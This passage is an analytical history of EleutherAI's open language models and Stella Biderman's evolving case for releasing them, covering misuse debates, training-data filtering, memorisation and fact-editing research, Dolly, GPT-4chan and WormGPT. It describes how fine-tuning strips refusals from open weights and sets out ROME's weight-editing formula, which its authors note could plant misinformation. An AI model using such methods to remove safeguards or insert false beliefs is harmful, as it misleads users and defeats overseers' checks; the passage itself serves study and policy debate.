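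The analogy with Photoshop is weakest on volume, because a forger has to make each picture, while a language model can write thousands of comments unattended. A company that runs the model on its own servers can refuse a request or notice a customer generating fake reviews in bulk, but open release gives up that defence. Developers can still train an open model to refuse, but WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that removing such guardrails, which used to take time and expertise, has recently become much easier. GPT-Neo and GPT-J had no such guardrails, since EleutherAI had trained them only to predict text. The group was right that withholding models would not repair public debate, but withholding them could still reduce harm.

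Stephen Casper, a safeguards researcher at MIT, writes in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that making open models safer is probably the most important use of safeguards research. On this view, developers can release a model and also make it harder to misuse, a position the 2021 post did not consider. Biderman later worked on a method for doing this.

### The case Biderman signed in 2022

EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model trained on CoreWeave's GPUs, in February 2022, and the paper about it contains a long defence of the release. Biderman was one of the paper's three lead authors and the project's lead scientist and manager, so she put her name to the argument, though she may not have written much of it. The list of contributions credits Gao, Leahy, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell with the part on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals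 people intend. It credits Biderman and Hallahan with the part on environmental impact and names nobody for the rest of the defence.

Some of the defence comes from the 2021 post. Black and colleagues expected the model to be of little help to the companies pushing hardest for new capabilities, because those companies already had stronger models. They also thought the most important thing to know was that scaling worked at all. For this they cite the post and a 2021 article by Leahy and Biderman, which suggests she already shared the view that year.

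Black and colleagues had more evidence for the benefits of open release than EleutherAI had offered in 2021. They list seven works on the limits and ethics of language models that earlier public releases had made possible. One of these dates from 2020, before GPT-Neo, so the list supports open models in general rather than EleutherAI's in particular. They also describe other researchers' finding, which depended on open data, that GPT-J was better at sums that appeared more often in the Pile. Black and colleagues expected the same of GPT-3 but could not check, because OpenAI had not released its training data.

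The more political part of the paper concerns who gets to use the technology. Black and colleagues objected that opponents of release don't propose to give up language models themselves and only want to keep them from other people. Black and colleagues also considered companies and governments far more likely to do large-scale harm than "a random individual". The 2021 post had presented rich organisations mainly as people nobody could stop, but here they are the chief danger. Comparing them with a single individual is not quite right, though, because open release gives the model to everyone at once, so what matters is the harm that all those individuals might do between them.

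Black and colleagues also write in the paper that their argument depends on the circumstances of this release, and they ask other developers to think about what they release, how and when. This advice applies to the next model anyone might build, unlike a ban on quadrillion-parameter models.

Biderman and Hallahan's part covers the model's energy use and emissions, which the 2021 post had ignored. They recorded 66.24 megawatt-hours of electricity for developing, training and testing the model, and calculated emissions of 31.73 metric tons of carbon dioxide. They call this "almost exactly 10%" of a widely quoted estimate of 284 tons for an earlier project, although it is closer to 11%. At one point they also give the total as just under 35 metric tons, apparently because someone confused metric tons with the smaller American ton. They acknowledge that the earlier project was a different kind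 of research, so the comparison mainly shows that the 284-ton estimate is not typical.

The group also wanted to release partly trained copies of the model, saved every 1,000 steps, so that others could study how it learned. It offered them to anyone who asked, but according to EleutherAI's second retrospective, which covers events to the end of 2022, nobody had made a serious request.

### Biderman's own case in 2023

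Biderman set out her reasons most fully in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, her signed statement to the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that Senator Chuck Schumer convened in 2023. She argued that outsiders must be able to study AI systems without a company's approval, and complained that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who test their models' limits. Because EleutherAI publishes its training data, people can check whether it includes their writing, and researchers can tell whether a model's output is made up or draws on that data.

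She made a similar case for open tests. The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark in different papers, and the only remedy she saw was to publish the test code, data and setup. EleutherAI had run into this problem with GPT-Neo's HellaSwag scores.

Biderman's main example of the harm done by secrecy was Minerva, a mathematical language model that Google built in 2022. She wrote that mathematicians had hardly used it because Google didn't let them. Academics who helped build a related system, Baldur, lost access to it when the project ended. She wanted the government to pay for computing power for public research, and she warned that other countries were overtaking the United States. Only the smallest of the five largest publicly released language models was American.

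The 2021 post also called for research access and expressed distrust of paid services as a safety measure. Biderman wrote that the safety filters on commercial models were better at making them "look safe than actually be safe". But she did not argue that OpenAI had already caused the harm, or discuss whether a future model might be too dangerous to release. The 2021 post was mostly about the risks of advanced AI, whereas her statement was about science, accountability and the power of a few companies.

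Much of Biderman's case is for open data and open tests, which do not always come with open weights. She complained that some companies released their weights but not their training data, and she thought fear of copyright claims was one reason. She wrote that every month she spoke to another organisation that wanted to be more open but was unsure of the law. Above all, she wanted the forum to remember from her statement the need for clarity about copyright and AI training.

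Her argument is weaker on misuse, because showing that closed models are less safe than their makers claim doesn't show that open ones are safe. If users can easily get around the filters on a company's servers, they can even more easily remove filters from a model on their own computers.

Biderman was more direct about the danger in her interview with The Changelog the same year. When the hosts asked whether she was afraid of where AI was heading, she said that many fears about GPT-3 had not come true and that "we got really lucky, because it wasn't that dangerous". She added that somebody would probably develop something that dangerous one day. In 2021 EleutherAI had been "quite confident" that models of this size could not end the world, while Biderman was talking about harm more generally. Still, if the good outcome was partly luck, it is a weak reason to expect the same from a stronger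 model. Biderman herself concluded that researchers should build tools to help people respond to the next big change.

Biderman described training models as a means to an end, since the group's aim was to study them. Once others began to release large models, EleutherAI could spend more time on that research. Her own work was about tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. For this, EleutherAI built Pythia, a set of models of different sizes, all trained on the same public text in the same order. She hoped developers would eventually be able to choose in advance what a model would memorise.

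### Leahy's departure

In 2019, before he founded EleutherAI, Leahy rebuilt GPT-2 but withheld it after AI safety researchers persuaded him that publishing it would set a bad precedent. By February 2022 he was defending release again, as a co-author of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper. Weeks later he and Black launched Conjecture, an alignment company.

In a farewell statement that EleutherAI published, Leahy wrote that AI was advancing rapidly and that the alignment problem was "still far from being solved". He was grateful to the group for the skills and friendships he needed for his next steps. He did not say whether releasing the models had been right or wrong. He also agreed to join the board of the non-profit institute that EleutherAI was becoming, so his departure was hardly a public break with its policy. In its retrospective, the group joked that at Conjecture he could legally force employees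 "to not share infohazards", meaning information that is dangerous to spread. The joke hints at more secrecy than on EleutherAI's public server, but the words are not Leahy's and do not mention model weights.

Biderman had offers from companies too, but according to the retrospective, she turned them down because she felt she ought to keep working on open models. She spent the summer of 2022 planning the institute and went on to run it with Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit.

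### Her views in 2025 and 2026

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), which Biderman co-wrote, is about filtering dangerous material out of training data. Developers usually make a model safer by training it, at the end, to refuse certain requests. The dangerous knowledge is still in the weights, so anyone who has them can train the model a little further until it answers. If developers remove the relevant texts before training begins, much less hidden knowledge is left to recover, and an attacker has to find the material and teach it to the model. *Deep Ignorance* concludes that filtering builds "tamper-resistant safeguards" into open models.

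This was a change from the 2021 post, which had treated the choice as releasing a model or withholding it. It also fits Biderman's interest in how training data shapes a model. But filtering has limits, because a user can still put the missing information in the prompt, and developers can't easily filter out skills such as programming, which are useful to attackers and to everyone else. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsettled questions how well safeguards for open models work and how much risk these models add to that from closed ones.

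Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Stella Biderman* quotes several remarks she made on an August 2026 episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck. If the goal were to make the world as safe as possible, she said, "I don't think that people should be developing frontier AI models". This goes further than anything in the 2021 post or her Senate statement, but she was objecting to the development of the most advanced models by open and closed companies alike, not to the release of weights in particular. She also wanted AI systems to be "less agentic", or less inclined to act on their own, and said that recent progress had surprised her even though she had long expected it to be fast.

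On cybersecurity, she still favoured wide access. She saw no reason to believe wide access would help attackers more than defenders in the long run, and said that giving defenders access to AI had been shown to improve security on average. Microsoft (2026) published a letter with a similar argument that month. The letter warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since outsiders can't see when those models go wrong.

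Even if Biderman is right about software, her argument may not apply to weapons, because defenders can fix a flaw in a program within days of finding it but can't protect a population against a new pathogen nearly as quickly. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* weighs the harms and benefits of open models that could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Its author worries most about AI systems taking over, but considers precautions against these weapons easily worthwhile.

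Some people who favour open models also no longer shared her confidence about cybersecurity. In October 2026 Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand, two advocates of such models, recorded a podcast episode, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, asking whether they had been wrong about the risks.

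## How the models were received and used, 2021 to 2026

EleutherAI's members thought of GPT-Neo as a pair of small models and did not expect many people to care about it. In the group's July 2021 retrospective, Biderman's recorded reaction to the response is "Damn". EleutherAI said that people had by then downloaded its models from Hugging Face more than 100,000 times. Most of those downloads were probably of GPT-Neo, since Hugging Face did not add GPT-J to its Transformers library until the end of August. The number of users was probably much lower, because download counts usually include repeat and automated downloads.

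The retrospective singles out a WIRED article by Will Knight, *This AI Can Generate Convincing Text—and Anyone Can Use It*, and mentions later ones. The Batch's *Language Models Want to Be Free* used the name GPT-Neo for the full-size copy of GPT-3 that the group still hoped to build. Leahy told the newsletter that the group might finish it as early as August 2021. The largest model the group built toward that goal was GPT-NeoX-20B, about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

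Some of the coverage was too generous. In a guest article for VentureBeat (2021), Abhishek Iyer, the founder of a text-mining company, concluded that GPT-Neo 2.7B was better than a GPT-3 model of the same size. He had assumed that OpenAI's Ada was that size, but it was probably much smaller. He also judged GPT-Neo's writing to be as good as the full-size GPT-3's, based on three examples. One of them contradicts itself, saying that unicorns learned English by watching humans in their valley and, a few lines later, that there is no sign humans have ever been there.

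In June, VentureBeat reported that GPT-J could prove simple theorems, but its example was the sample proof about cyclic groups, which assumed its conclusion. The article correctly named Ben Wang as the leader of the work. Leahy spoke for the group and called GPT-J the best open model of its kind "by a pretty wide margin".

### Jack Clark's question for Google

In *Import AI 253*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, saw GPT-J as a sign of a "multi-polar AI world", in which a growing number of groups would follow their own strategies for building and releasing AI. He hinted that he disagreed with some of EleutherAI's reasons for releasing its models, without specifying which, but he was glad the group had published them. He was more troubled by Google, which was lending the TPUs while hardly acknowledging it. He asked whether Google wanted language models to spread across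 the open internet, and who at the company had decided to support the project.

Google does not appear to have answered him publicly. The rules of its TPU Research Cloud, which lent EleutherAI its chips, are a partial answer. VentureBeat reported that Google expected projects in the programme to share their code and models, as EleutherAI did when it published the weights. But these rules covered research projects in general, so they don't show that anyone at Google had considered language models in particular.

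Some Google staff did work with the project. A copy of GPT-J's download page on Hugging Face includes thanks to the company's Cloud TPU team for early access to the alpha version of a service. Someone at Google therefore probably knew the group was using its chips, but the page doesn't show how far up the company anyone approved of the release.

### Editing facts inside GPT-J

In her 2023 Senate statement, Biderman wrote that hundreds of researchers had used EleutherAI's models, and she linked to four studies as examples. In one of them, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues tried to find where a language model stores a fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They did this in three runs:

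1. They gave the model the text "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded the numbers inside it at every token and layer as it predicted "Seattle".
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the tokens for "Space Needle", so that it would probably get the answer wrong.
3. They repeated the noisy run but restored the recorded numbers at a single token and layer, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

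Meng and colleagues first did this for 1,000 facts on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the numbers at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward blocks accounted for most of the effect at that token, peaking at 6.6 points compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve what the model has learned about a subject.

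To test this, they tried to change a fact by rewriting one table of weights, W, in one of those blocks. They treated the table as a memory that takes in a list of numbers representing the subject, the key k, and returns a list representing what the model knows about it. To make the key return a new list v instead, their method, ROME, uses this formula:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

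C is a table of statistics about the keys that ordinary text produces, and it helps protect the other facts in the memory. In the simplest case, C has no effect. Suppose the key is (1, 0), W currently returns (0.2, 0.5) for it, and the new fact requires (0.9, 0.1). The formula adds the difference, (0.7, −0.4), to the first column of W and leaves the second column alone. The key (1, 0) now returns (0.9, 0.1), and the key (0, 1) still returns what it did before.

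Meng and colleagues then tried to insert 2,000 false facts into GPT-J, one at a time. In the table below, the first two columns of figures show how often the model assigned the false answer a higher probability than the true one, first in the original wording and then in other wordings. The next column shows how often the true answer remained more probable for related subjects, which the edit should not have changed. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low figure reduces it sharply.

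| Method | Original wording | Other wordings | Related subjects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before editing | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% | 23.6 |
| Ordinary further training | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% | 25.5 |
| Further training with limited changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% | 68.7 |
| MEND, an earlier editing method | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% | 63.2 |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% | 91.5 |

Ordinary training taught GPT-J the false fact but damaged its answers on nearly all related subjects. ROME also taught it the fact, and its score on related subjects fell by about four points. ROME changes one fact at a time and in one direction only, so "the Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Meng and colleagues also warned that people could use such methods to plant misinformation in a model.

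The researchers had to read and replace numbers inside the model while it ran and then rewrite its weights, which supports EleutherAI's claim that some research needs open models. But they did their detailed search for stored facts on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released, so the study could have gone ahead without EleutherAI. GPT-J let them show that the editing method still worked on a model four times as large, with its blocks arranged differently.

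### Memorised text from the Pile

Another study Biderman cited needed the training data as well as the weights. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured how much of the Pile EleutherAI's models could repeat word for word. The researchers gave a model the beginning of a passage from the Pile and had it generate the most likely token at each step. They counted the passage as memorised if the model's next 50 tokens, about 25 words, matched the original exactly.

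Testing the whole Pile this way would have taken one GPU more than 30 years, so they used a sample of roughly 500,000 passages of different lengths. They deliberately included many passages that occur repeatedly in the Pile, in order to see what repetition does. Three things made a model more likely to repeat a passage:

- **Size:** a model with ten times as many parameters repeated 19 percentage points more of the sample.
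- **Repetition:** the more often a passage occurred in the Pile, the more likely the models were to have memorised it.
- **Length of the prompt:** GPT-J completed 33 per cent of passages after seeing 50 tokens and 65 per cent after seeing 450.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether larger models were simply better at guessing by giving the same passages to GPT-2, which had not been trained on the Pile. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while the GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent. Most of GPT-Neo's success must therefore have come from memory.

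These percentages are far higher than they would be for typical text because the sample has so many repeated passages. In a random sample of the Pile, GPT-J completed 7 per cent of 1,000-token passages, compared with 2 per cent for GPT-2. From such results, the researchers estimated that GPT-J had memorised at least 1 per cent of the Pile.

Carlini and colleagues also tested Meta's OPT models, which were trained on a collection that overlaps with the Pile. Even the 66-billion-parameter OPT repeated less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo, which has 125 million parameters. Meta might have prevented memorisation by removing duplicates, or OPT might have memorised other parts of its training data. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had the models' weights but not the training data.

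### The books in the Pile

Memorisation also matters to authors, because the Pile includes the Books3 collection. Authors have sued several AI companies for training on Books3 and other pirated books. Carlini and colleagues were mainly concerned with privacy and measured memorisation across the Pile as a whole, so their figures don't show how much of any particular book GPT-J can reproduce. But their results suggest that a model is more likely to repeat a passage quoted in many documents than one that appears in only one book.

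Biderman had dealt with consent and copyright from the start, writing the parts of the Pile paper that cover them. In her Senate statement, she listed several questions of "great interest to policymakers and creators", including what makes a model repeat long strings of its training text. She argued that only people with access to the data could answer that question. She also wrote that "openness is a liability". EleutherAI's position illustrates this, since authors can check the Pile for their work but can't check a company's secret collection.

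Biderman asked for clearer copyright law that would also preserve access to training data for researchers, auditors and the public as well as companies. This is a good argument for letting people inspect the data, but it doesn't settle whether EleutherAI should have used the books without their authors' permission. Clearer law could as easily go against the group as in its favour.

### Dolly

Companies used GPT-J too. Biderman's statement links to an Amazon article about how Mantium ran the model quickly on Amazon's cloud. A better-known example is the first version of Dolly, a chatbot-style model from the software company Databricks. Conover, Hayes and colleagues (2023) described in *Hello Dolly* how they made it by training GPT-J for another 30 minutes on one machine, using examples of instructions and good responses.

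GPT-J was trained only to continue text, so it often failed to follow instructions. When Databricks prompted it for a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe, it produced a conversation in which someone advises against writing love letters to dead people, while Dolly, Databricks' fine-tuned version of GPT-J, wrote the letter. When prompted for five science-fiction books, GPT-J produced a first-person complaint about procrastination, while Dolly gave a list that included *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* twice.

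Conover and colleagues were surprised that a "dated" model worked so well. They suggested that much of ChatGPT's quality might come from this kind of training rather than from a larger or better underlying model. Their examples show that a little training made GPT-J far better at following instructions, but not that it added knowledge or brought the model close to ChatGPT, since they published no scores comparing the two. They thanked EleutherAI and wrote that Dolly would have been impossible without GPT-J.

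GPT-J's licence allowed commercial use, but the extra examples that Databricks used to train Dolly came with licence restrictions, which Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about language models, regretted. Databricks had taken the examples from Alpaca, a Stanford project that generated them with one of OpenAI's models. Within three weeks Databricks had replaced Dolly with a second version that businesses could use freely. Willison noted that 5,000 employees had helped to write 15,000 new examples for it. The company also switched from GPT-J to Pythia, the set of models that Biderman had planned and promoted within EleutherAI, so her connection to the second Dolly is much closer than to the first.

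### The 4chan bots and WormGPT

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about GPT-4chan, his modified version of GPT-J. He had trained it further on three and a half years of posts from a 4chan message board known for racist and misogynist abuse. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, put the total at 134.5 million posts. After training the model, Kilcher used ten bots to post its output on the board without telling users. Over two 24-hour periods the bots wrote about 30,000 posts, a tenth of all posts on the board.

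EleutherAI had tried to keep the worst material out of the Pile. VentureBeat reported in 2021 that the group had analysed the data for bias and left out some collections. Biderman led the Pile's data analysis, so this was partly her work. But users of an open model can still train it on such material themselves.

Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face. According to The Gradient (2022), people downloaded it more than 1,400 times before the company blocked access, and by then others had posted copies elsewhere. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, objected that he had experimented on people without their consent. Later that month hundreds of researchers and developers signed a statement condemning him. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* lists people from OpenAI, Google and Stanford among the signatories.

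Kilcher replied that nobody had shown him a concrete example of harm, and that any harm people could do with his model they could also do with GPT-2 or GPT-J. The Gradient answered that a model already trained to produce hate speech saves an abuser work. This seems right, but it is a stronger objection to Kilcher's release than to EleutherAI's. Anyone who wanted to train a model to produce hate speech could already use GPT-2, though the resulting posts would probably have been less convincing.

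He also claimed that GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-3, based on tests he had run with EleutherAI's evaluation harness. The Gradient pointed out that all the models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part, because the questions play on common misconceptions. Training that merely made GPT-J's answers more random would therefore have raised its score.

The evidence is weaker for WormGPT, a chatbot that a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer began selling to cybercriminals in 2023. He told Krebs on Security (2023) that it had used GPT-J since its launch and had about 200 paying customers. Nobody else confirmed either claim, and he would not discuss where his models came from. In a test, the security company SlashNext had WormGPT write an email to trick an employee into paying a fake invoice, and found the result remarkably persuasive. Sophos, another security company, looked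 through four criminal forums and found a lot of scepticism about AI tools, including accusations that some products like WormGPT were scams.

Biderman does not seem to have commented publicly on either case. In both cases, open release helped people with few resources do things EleutherAI would not have wanted, but neither case shows that the chatbot caused serious harm.

### Overtaken, but still useful

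GPT-J lost its place as the largest public English language model within about eight months. In its second retrospective, EleutherAI describes Meta's FairSeq Dense 13B as the largest just before GPT-NeoX-20B came out in February 2022. Black and colleagues then called GPT-NeoX-20B the largest model of its kind with public weights, but by the end of 2022 it was tied with two others for sixth place, and the largest open model was the size of the original GPT-3.

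Wang and Gao left for OpenAI in 2022. According to a March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's *GPT-J* article, the model is still available, but its web demonstration no longer works and development stopped in 2021.

Researchers kept using the older models for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of the text they produced. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) used the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo because its output could be checked against the Pile and because a small model is easier to examine weight by weight. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, found that studies of memorisation used the GPT-Neo and Pythia models more than any others.

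By 2024, researchers were already moving from GPT-Neo to Pythia, which was also trained on the Pile and has many checkpoints saved during training. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) uses Pythia for most of its main experiments and GPT-Neo 1.3B only in a supporting role. It is less clear how much researchers still used GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2025 and 2026.

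### Who got the credit

Later accounts were often unclear about who had made what. Thompson (2023), in *Connor Leahy (EleutherAI/GPT-J) interview transcripts*, calls Leahy "the creator of GPT-J". The 2021 credit list includes only Wang and Komatsuzaki, and both interviews on Thompson's page predate the model's release. Leahy had often spoken for EleutherAI in the press, which may explain the mistake.

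Biderman sometimes got too much credit as well. Iyer counted her among the people who formed EleutherAI, although she joined after its founding. He also named Leahy, Gao, Black and Phil Wang. The same five people are credited on GPT-Neo, so he may have mistaken the model's authors for the group's founders. Another page on Thompson's site lists these five as EleutherAI's "core team", in the same order as the GPT-Neo citation.

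Academic citations can also associate her with GPT-J. Carlini and colleagues treat GPT-J as the largest GPT-Neo model and cite both the GPT-Neo software, which lists Biderman as an author, and Wang and Komatsuzaki's release. Meng and colleagues cite only Wang and Komatsuzaki. Mozilla's profile of Biderman correctly omits GPT-J from her work, which it lists as including GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B and several other projects.

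Biderman wrote "we" when she described the models to the Senate forum. She claimed that GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B had each been the world's largest open-source language model when it came out. She left out the exception for Megatron-11B that she and her co-authors had made for the first two models in their 2022 paper on EleutherAI.
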